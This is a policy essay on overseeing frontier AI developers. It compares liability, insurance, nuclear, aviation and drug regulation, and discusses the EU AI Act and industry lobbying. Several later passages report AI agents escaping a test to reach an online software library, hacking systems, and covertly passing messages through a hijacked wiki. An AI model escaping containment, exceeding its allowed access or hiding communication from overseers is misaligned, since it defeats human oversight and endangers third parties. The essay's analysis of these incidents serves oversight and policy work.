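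It is harder to check whether a developer has shared complete records of training and internal use. Bekavac and Palmieri found what the official tools left out because they could collect the original posts themselves. A researcher who received part of a training record would have nothing to compare it with, and might never learn that the developer had omitted the worrying part. Embedded evaluators can reduce this problem if they can search the records themselves. A law could also list the records developers must keep and describe, such as saved copies of a model and logs of its internal use, so researchers would not have to guess what to ask for.

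The dispute over Meta's election study suggests that researchers also need either a fixed version of a model or a dated record of every change, because a developer can change the model or its safeguards while outsiders are testing it. They need faster decisions than European regulators have managed, too. The refusal of the TikTok application alone took almost four months, and a frontier developer might have replaced its model by then.

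## Whether liability makes hazardous industries safer

Liability, unlike researcher access, does not depend on an outsider spotting a danger in time. Since the 1950s, American courts and legislatures have raised liability in some hazardous industries and capped or removed it in others, so researchers can study how companies responded.

### Moving dangerous work to companies with few assets

A large company can try to avoid liability by paying a small one to do its dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a company run by two of its former employees. Pesticide dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. According to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), Life Sciences was worth 32 dollars when the government fined it 3.8 million dollars,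 and it never paid the fine.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied the entry of small firms across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability for hazardous work increased. They focused on hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, because a small company may have closed by the time its workers fall ill. They concluded that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20 percent.

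That figure may overstate evasion, because the study measured new firms and did not follow dangerous work from one company to another. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows mathematically that small firms can multiply even when every company can pay its liabilities in full. If liability costs rise steeply with a firm's output, each firm does best by producing less, which leaves room for new firms. In the model, those new firms are as careful as society would want.

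There is stronger evidence that companies take less care when a subsidiary's insolvency can shield them from cleanup costs. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up toxic sites left by an insolvent subsidiary. The ruling changed the law in some parts of the country, while courts elsewhere already applied a similar rule. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in the two areas, using data on 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, ground pollution at plants whose parents had gained protection rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. Production changes to reduce pollution became 15 to 17 percent less common.

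Production and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution did not come from extra output. The pollution was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where parents had the most to gain from the ruling. A frontier developer could likewise place a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets, so a liability law for AI would need to reach the parent company.

Evidence on toxic spills is less clear. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe, but only after they adjusted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. Simpler comparisons showed no benefit, so the result depends on how well that adjustment works. They also saw signs that riskier work was moving to small firms,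 although they add in another version of the paper that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

Compulsory insurance appears to make small companies more careful. In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets, and insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations of water-protection rules then fell among small drillers but not among large ones. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms also produced less, and that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

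The large drillers are a useful comparison because they could already pay for most accidents, so the rule gave them little reason to change. Texas insurers could judge a driller by its record, but a frontier AI developer that has never caused a catastrophe has no comparable record, whether it has been careful or lucky.

### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the federal limits on liability and let states set their own. Most coastal states did not limit what a company might owe. Tanker owners were already strictly liable for spills under several federal laws, so the main change was how much they might have to pay.

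The industry warned that responsible shipping companies would leave American waters to badly maintained ships whose owners had nothing to lose. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) tested this prediction with government shipping records. About 20 major oil companies carried 28.8 percent of domestic crude oil shipments themselves in 1989, 62.2 percent in 1990, and 66.7 percent in 1996.

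Brooks attributes this to the chance that a court or the public would blame the oil company for a contractor's spill. In his example, an accident costs 1,000 and the contractor can pay only about half. Hiring the contractor saves the oil company money unless it has at least a 70 percent chance of having to pay the rest. If the accident costs 2,000, the threshold falls to about 57 percent, because a careless contractor then exposes the oil company to a much larger bill.

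The companies' share more than doubled in the 1990 figures, even though Congress did not pass the law until August of that year. The companies may have started to change after the spill, but some of the jump could reflect a change in the records. Some companies also tried to protect themselves in other ways. Exxon moved its shipping into a subsidiary with a different name, although it denied doing so to avoid liability, and Texaco took its name off its tankers. Still, the data do not show the mass transfer to contractors that the industry predicted.

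Large oil spills became much rarer. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) counted 18 spills of more than a million gallons from tankers and barges in American waters between 1973 and 1990, or about one a year, and none between 1991 and 1995. If such spills had continued at random at the old rate, the chance of five years without one would have been less than 1 percent, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

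The same law also required tankers to have double hulls, which can keep oil from escaping when a ship runs aground. That rule can't explain much of the early improvement, because the phase-out of single-hulled ships began only in 1995. According to a National Academies summary, double-hulled ships made up 4 percent of the world's tankers in 1990 and 10 percent in 1994.

This leaves liability as a plausible cause, but there were others. The companies that hired tankers were inspecting them more thoroughly, crews were training for spills, and several states had introduced their own rules. The National Research Council found only anecdotal evidence that fear of liability had improved the ships, and said poor data prevented a firm conclusion. However, an analyst in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Decline listed for spills off the US* called the 1990 law the likely main reason for the decline.

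Oil shipping was also unusually well suited to liability, because investigators could usually trace a large spill to a ship and the major oil companies could pay enormous bills. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on restoration and private settlements after the Exxon Valdez spill. Even so, the government did not rely on liability alone. The National Research Council calculated that a complete switch to double hulls would prevent four out of five spills caused by collisions and groundings.

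### Implant suppliers that left the market

Liability can also make a company stop selling something useful. In the 1980s the American company Vitek made a popular jaw implant that later began to break apart in patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from these sales. It won every case that went to trial, but defending itself against 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost more than 40 million dollars.

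DuPont then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other suppliers followed. In one survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers lost suppliers too, although their products had not caused the original injuries.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had their own safety problems. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to suppliers abroad. This makes it less likely that the decline happened because patients or doctors lost interest in implants.

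In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting began to recover four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least 4.1 billion dollars a year, but this is not a net cost, because they did not measure how many injuries the lawsuits prevented.

Liability does not always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo describe earlier work in which companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, perhaps because safer designs saved them money. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their later study of medical-device lawsuits, found that companies introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits, but not in others, and that patenting did not slow. The damage after Vitek may have been unusually wide because a few suppliers served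 the whole industry.

Frontier developers are in a similar position, since thousands of companies build products on a few models. A developer might ban medical uses if one lawsuit could cost more than all its sales to medical customers. But the case for exempting the supplier is weaker in AI, because a developer can monitor how customers use its model and change the model's behaviour, whereas DuPont could do little about an implant once it had sold the material.

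### Childhood vaccines and the no-fault fund

In the early 1980s, American parents filed many lawsuits alleging that the whooping cough vaccine had injured their children. Several manufacturers stopped making it, and prices rose sharply. Congress feared shortages and in 1986 created a no-fault compensation fund, financed by a small tax on each dose. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but the fund limits payments for pain and suffering to 250,000 dollars. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked most of the remaining lawsuits by ruling that families could not sue over a vaccine's design.

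In the most visible change to vaccines after Congress limited manufacturers' liability in 1986, the United States replaced the old whooping cough vaccine during the 1990s with a purified version that caused fewer side effects. If lawsuits had been the main thing keeping vaccines safe, manufacturers should have become less careful instead. The earlier lawsuits may have encouraged companies to develop the purified vaccine, but Japan had been using a similar one since 1981, and American health officials recommended the change.

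Galasso and Luo cite research by the economist Amy Finkelstein on three policies, including the no-fault fund, that made existing vaccines more profitable. Clinical trials of new vaccines rose about 2.5-fold under these policies. The figure combines the effects of all three, so it doesn't show how much the fund contributed, and more trials do not necessarily mean safer vaccines.

Vaccine makers still needed government approval for each product, and the 1986 law required doctors to report certain injuries. The fund replaced lawsuits in an industry that already had a strong regulator. Giving AI developers the same protection without a regulator would remove one source of pressure on them without replacing it.

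### Nuclear power and the cap on liability

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for an industry whose worst accident could cost more than any company owns. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only a small part of that risk, and utilities would not build reactors without protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for an accident. At first, the government promised to pay part of the damages up to the cap, but in 1975 Congress began to replace that promise with a pool that reactor owners funded.

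The cover now has two layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for each site | The owner, through yearly premiums | $500 million |
| Shared pool, used only after a large accident | Every reactor owner, up to about $166 million per reactor | $15.8 billion |
| Total available to victims | | $16.3 billion |

If damages exceed the total, Congress decides whether and how to compensate the remaining victims. After a serious release of radiation, owners give up many of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Kierans and colleagues point out that operators can be liable for harm that outsiders cause if the plant's security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would cover a developer whose poor security let a criminal steal a dangerous model.

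Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because reactor owners pay nothing for the risk of damage above 16.3 billion dollars. The cap's value to owners depends on how likely a very large accident is. An accident costing 100 billion dollars, for example, would leave about 84 billion uncovered. If each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident each year, the cap is worth about 84,000 dollars per reactor a year, rising to 8.4 million if the chance is one in 10,000. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about 600,000 dollars per reactor a year.

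Defenders of the cap answer that no company could pay 100 billion dollars anyway. Without the law, victims might have to pursue one bankrupt owner, whereas the pool lets them draw on the whole industry's money. This is a good argument for the pool, but it does not fully justify the cap, because Congress could have kept the pool and also let victims sue for whatever else the responsible company owned.

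Japan shows that unlimited liability is not enough to make an industry safe. Since 1961 its law has made nuclear operators strictly liable for accidents, without limit, but they had to arrange cover of only 120 billion yen for each site. In 2016 the government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including dismantling the plant, at 21.5 trillion yen, about 180 times as much. The operator survived only with state support. Kierans and colleagues cite research that blames Japan's oversight system for "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the disaster. Unlimited liability clearly meant little when the company could not pay, though a single disaster can't prove that the rule had no effect.

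**Inspection by other operators.** In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the cleanup cost the owner and others about $1 billion. All other reactor operators faced new rules and a more hostile public. Later in 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants.

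INPO sends teams of specialists, including staff from other companies, to each plant about every two years. It rates the plant and presents the results to the chief executive and to the heads of rival operators, but not to the public. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer covers damage to the plant and the cost of long shutdowns, so a poor rating can cost an operator money even if nobody outside the plant sues.

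American nuclear plants became more reliable after INPO began its work. Each reactor averaged about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. However, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same period, and the price of electricity gave companies a strong reason to keep their plants running. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group that would separate its effect from these other influences.

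Peer pressure alone did not always get managers to fix problems. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without success. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to replace its leaders, and the chief executive left. The regulator's power to close the plant gave INPO's criticism much more force.

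Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI companies might voluntarily accept strict safety standards in return for a liability cap like the one in Price-Anderson. The nuclear record gives little support for a voluntary exchange, because nobody can run an American reactor without a federal licence. It better supports combining a shared pool and mutual inspection with a regulator. AI developers would have weaker reasons than reactor owners to inspect one another, because a meltdown destroys the operator's own plant, while a disaster caused by an AI model may leave its developer's data centres intact.

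### Lawsuits over chatbots

The first important test of liability for AI companies concerns harm to individual users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google, which had close business ties to it. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with the chatbots.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She ruled that Character.AI's app could count as a product for claims about its design, so Garcia could use product liability law. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the US Constitution. Other courts do not have to follow the decision, but it weakened two of the defences that AI companies were most likely to use.

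In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and similar cases brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. The families avoided a long trial, but no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths, and other companies did not learn what such a case might cost them.

OpenAI faced its first such lawsuit in August 2025, from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, several of them over deaths. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Proving that a chatbot caused the harm will be hard in many of these cases, because a person in crisis may have had several serious problems before using one. But the companies keep the conversations, so courts have far better evidence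 about the chatbot's influence than about most other influences on a person's life.

Both companies changed their products:

- In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and said it would add parental controls.
- In September 2025, a month after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT.
- In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

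The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, especially for OpenAI, which announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued. But the lawsuits also brought intense publicity, and politicians were already responding. In the autumn of 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors. Character.AI cited questions from regulators when it announced its restrictions. The lawsuits probably sped up the changes, but nobody can say how many of the changes would have happened anyway, or how many injuries they have prevented.

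### What insurers are doing

The threat of lawsuits could lead insurers to press AI companies to reduce risks before harm occurs, as it did with Texas drillers. So far, many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

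An exclusion may make a business customer more cautious about using AI, but it does not reward a developer for making its model safer. It can also leave victims with less money to claim.

Some insurers do cover AI systems. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses each system before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for AI agents to a safety standard and outside audits.

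These policies mostly concern errors that a business can observe and measure, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information. They are a promising way to make ordinary products more reliable, but no study has yet tested whether insured systems cause less harm. The coverage available to frontier developers is also small compared with the damage from a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.3 percent of the damage from the $100 billion accident in the earlier example.

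### Which AI harms liability suits

The evidence that liability improves safety is strongest for injuries to identifiable people when the developer has good records and can afford to pay damages. Injuries attributed to chatbots fit this description fairly well, although it is hard to prove what caused them. Large companies are already changing products that families have sued over, and a law that made conversation records easier to get could strengthen the effect of liability.

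Liability also looks useful for deterring hacks by a company's own AI agents, if investigators can trace them. Such hacks resemble oil spills, since one company controls the source and the victim can often measure the loss. The pollution studies suggest that for liability to work, courts should be able to reach the parent company's assets, and a small developer with a dangerous system should have to carry insurance. Otherwise the riskiest work could move to companies that have few assets to lose.

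Imposing liability for medical and scientific uses of AI needs more caution. If developers withdrew from them as DuPont withdrew from implants, patients could lose treatments that help more people than they hurt. A no-fault fund might compensate patients without driving suppliers away, but only where a regulator already checks that the products are safe.

These industries give little reason to expect liability to reduce harms that are thinly spread or hard to trace, such as more convincing fraud or election interference.

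The evidence is weakest for catastrophes, because none of the industries discussed here has relied on lawsuits alone to prevent accidents larger than its companies could pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that judges sometimes limit damages for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair, so a developer might not expect to lose everything it owns even if it caused a catastrophe. A shared pool of money could help victims, but someone would still need the authority to stop a dangerous model before it caused harm.

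## Whether regulators can know enough and stay independent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close the Peach Bottom plant because it had the legal power to do so and knew that operators were sleeping on duty. A regulator of frontier AI would also need both power and knowledge. Economists have long doubted that regulators learn enough about the companies they oversee, or that regulators who do learn enough keep serving the public.

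Officials who know much less about a model than its developer may forbid something harmless or allow something dangerous. They can ask the developer, but they still have to judge the answer. Guha and colleagues argue that even disclosure rules work only if agencies have the expertise to pick out the relevant information and verify it.

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that this is the usual outcome, because a few companies have far more at stake in a rule than any member of the public. Suppose that weakening a safety rule would save five developers 300 million dollars each and expose 300 million people to an extra 10 dollars of expected harm each. The public's expected loss would be 3 billion dollars, twice the developers' gain. But each developer could sensibly spend tens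 of millions on lobbying, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save 10 dollars.

Industry can capture regulators without bribing them if officials hope for jobs in the industry or depend on its engineers to explain what is dangerous. Capture is also easy to allege wrongly, since a lenient rule may simply be a good one. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), therefore ask critics to show that a policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry deliberately caused the shift.

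### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning everyone else.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, fills that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to the space agency NASA, which removes the names. The reports go to NASA because pilots did not trust their regulator, the FAA, with them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received about two million reports.

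A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, and the transport secretary must respond within 90 days. It can't write rules or impose fines. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that investigators could criticise the FAA's rules as freely as an airline's maintenance. Victims can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over them.

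Flying has become much safer. According to *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Nobody can say how much of this 39-fold improvement came from reporting and investigation. Engines also became more reliable, new instruments warned pilots that they were too close to the ground, and simulators improved training. Airlines had their own strong reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and crews.

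A regulator can collect information and still fail to act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and a commercial plane near the airport had been within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

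The FAA also had a conflict of interest because, until 1996, the law required it to promote aviation as well as regulate it. It still relied on Boeing's employees to check Boeing's designs when it certified the 737 MAX.

AI has no equivalent of either aviation body. An accident board with legal powers could have examined OpenAI's safeguards after the Hugging Face hack without the company's agreement. Confidential reporting by individual engineers is also worth copying, because employees often see a near miss before their company decides whether it counts as one. Aviation's main advantage is that crashes tend to resemble earlier near misses. That is harder to reproduce in AI, where a catastrophe might have little in common with the hacks of 2026.

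### What drug approval costs and saves

Medicines are the best-studied example of products that a regulator must approve before anyone can sell them. Until 1962, an American company had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and it could start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries where regulators had allowed it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Congress responded by requiring controlled trials of effectiveness and explicit FDA approval before sale.

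This system reduces the regulator's disadvantage by making the company produce evidence that officials can check. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, officials can be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. An AI developer can test a model millions of times, but it can't observe thousands of societies using the model to measure how often a catastrophe occurs.

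Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law cost patients more than it saved them. The number of genuinely new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. He used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He then looked for savings from fewer useless drugs and found little, since doctors had apparently learned to avoid most of them. He estimated the net loss to consumers as equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

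Later research supports part of this. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. New drugs were therefore becoming harder to discover in both countries, but stricter rules probably made the American decline worse.

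Peltzman's estimate of the benefits looks weaker. When the FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had allowed before 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many had stayed on sale for years, so doctors were not as good at rejecting ineffective drugs as he had assumed. He also left out the benefit of preventing another thalidomide, and a similar omission would be serious in any such calculation for frontier AI.

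**The effect of deadlines.** Critics of slow drug approval point out that officials take the blame for a drug that kills people, while nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good one. In 1992 Congress tried to correct this by having companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to decide on most applications by a deadline. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew took away at most 56,000.

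But the deadlines seem to have affected the quality of decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying the FDA's most serious warning.

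These figures rest on few withdrawals, and the plausible range for the first runs from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. A larger study by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, but the result is still a warning for AI. If a law gave officials 30 days to clear a frontier model, they would face the same pressure with much less experience than drug reviewers have.

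### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act lets providers sell general-purpose models without prior approval, but they must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's current threshold.

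Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with developers and others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The code sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident:

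| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

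For a company with 20 billion dollars in revenue, a fine of 3 percent is 600 million dollars. That is 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation and twice the profit that the developer in the main example lost by waiting two months. But it is less than the 1 billion dollars the developer lost by waiting when a rival released immediately.

The act has already given officials information that American law did not require companies to report. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the act, though the incident fell below California's reporting threshold. But Soares says OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, an online library of software.

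In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki, using it to pass messages to one another. The episode did not fit neatly into the code's categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether the company met its duty to report promptly.

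### Whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. News emerged in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's hacks. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged the material insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

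Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The European Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' answers.

Any case will depend on whether an exemption applies for research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer who thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product in service. A Commission official replied that the office won't police the testing itself, but that the act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told MLex (2026) that the exemption can't create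 a "regulatory black hole" for agents that reach the real world.

The act's wording partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which seems to help the Commission. But the act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data, and neither company planned to attack anyone. The Commission also maintains that a provider's duties begin with a model's main training run, long before release. Its case is probably easier to make for a model that was already on sale, as one of the two in the Hugging Face hack was.

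The Commission's reading would protect the public better, because a hospital's computers are equally vulnerable to a released model and an unreleased one. A court may still find that the law covers only products and that only legislators can extend it. Even if the Commission wins, it would be acting after the escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that the more important question is which powers could prevent the next escape, such as the power to restrict a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

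### The people who enforce it

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people and expect to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

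The EU AI Office has also been short of money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared its budget of 46.5 million euros with the 100 million pounds Britain's AI Security Institute started with. At least two of the office's staff had moved to the British institute. Seventy people could read a great deal about a handful of frontier developers, but these units also have to deal with many smaller developers.

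Officials have also waited a long time for access to some models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos five months after the company announced it, but had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its September release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission's new powers may have made companies more cooperative, although OpenAI also had reason to seem helpful after the summer's hacks.

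The office also has two purposes, as the FAA did under its old mandate. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models and promotes what the European Commission calls an "innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". These aims often agree, but they can conflict, for example when an official has to restrict a European company's best model.

### Lobbying and the fight over American law

Developers have tried to shape these laws from the beginning. In 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the draft AI Act and that some of its suggestions had reached the final text. This does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because the suggestions might have improved the law. SB 53 comes closer because it lost its audit requirement when opponents objected, although OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law.

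AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than 100 million dollars in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is therefore divided, but members of the public who fear both the risks and the companies have no comparable fund.

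Much of the dispute is over whether federal law should override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Several draft bills in Congress would now override state rules, and some would add federal requirements in exchange.

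Companies can fairly complain about the cost of following 50 different laws. Replacing state laws with a strong federal standard would solve that problem, and might protect people in states that have no law. But overriding state laws without such a standard would remove the only binding American rules written for frontier models.

Congress has found it easier to block rules than to pass them. In September 2026 an objection in the Senate stopped a proposal for mandatory safety reviews of AI models. The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, so the objection is weak evidence of what most senators want. The alternative is a full debate, which most bills need 60 votes to get through. This procedure favors a small, well-funded group that wants no rule.

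The executive branch has not ruled out stronger oversight. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) mentions a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models, and a call by Google DeepMind's chief executive for a dedicated oversight body. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. Presidents, as well as companies, can threaten such an agency's independence. In March 2025 the president dismissed the commission's two Democratic members.

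### Rules that protect large companies

A company can also benefit from strict rules if they hurt its rivals more. Suppose complying with a law costs every developer 10 million dollars a year, whatever its size. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in 20 billion dollars a year and 10 percent for one that takes in 100 million. Guha and colleagues raise this concern about licensing, which OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023.

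Other industries provide some evidence that regulation can favor large companies. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that the FDA's rules sharply reduced research productivity at small drug companies but not at the largest, which gained sales as competition weakened. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market became 17 percent more concentrated, according to *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg. The number of suppliers later recovered, so some of the effect was temporary.

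SB 27 would exempt small developers, but challengers just above the threshold would still face its duties. Lawmakers could increase duties gradually with size and have a public body supply shared tests so that newcomers do not have to build their own. Neither measure helps if the large companies write the tests.

### Making society harder to hurt

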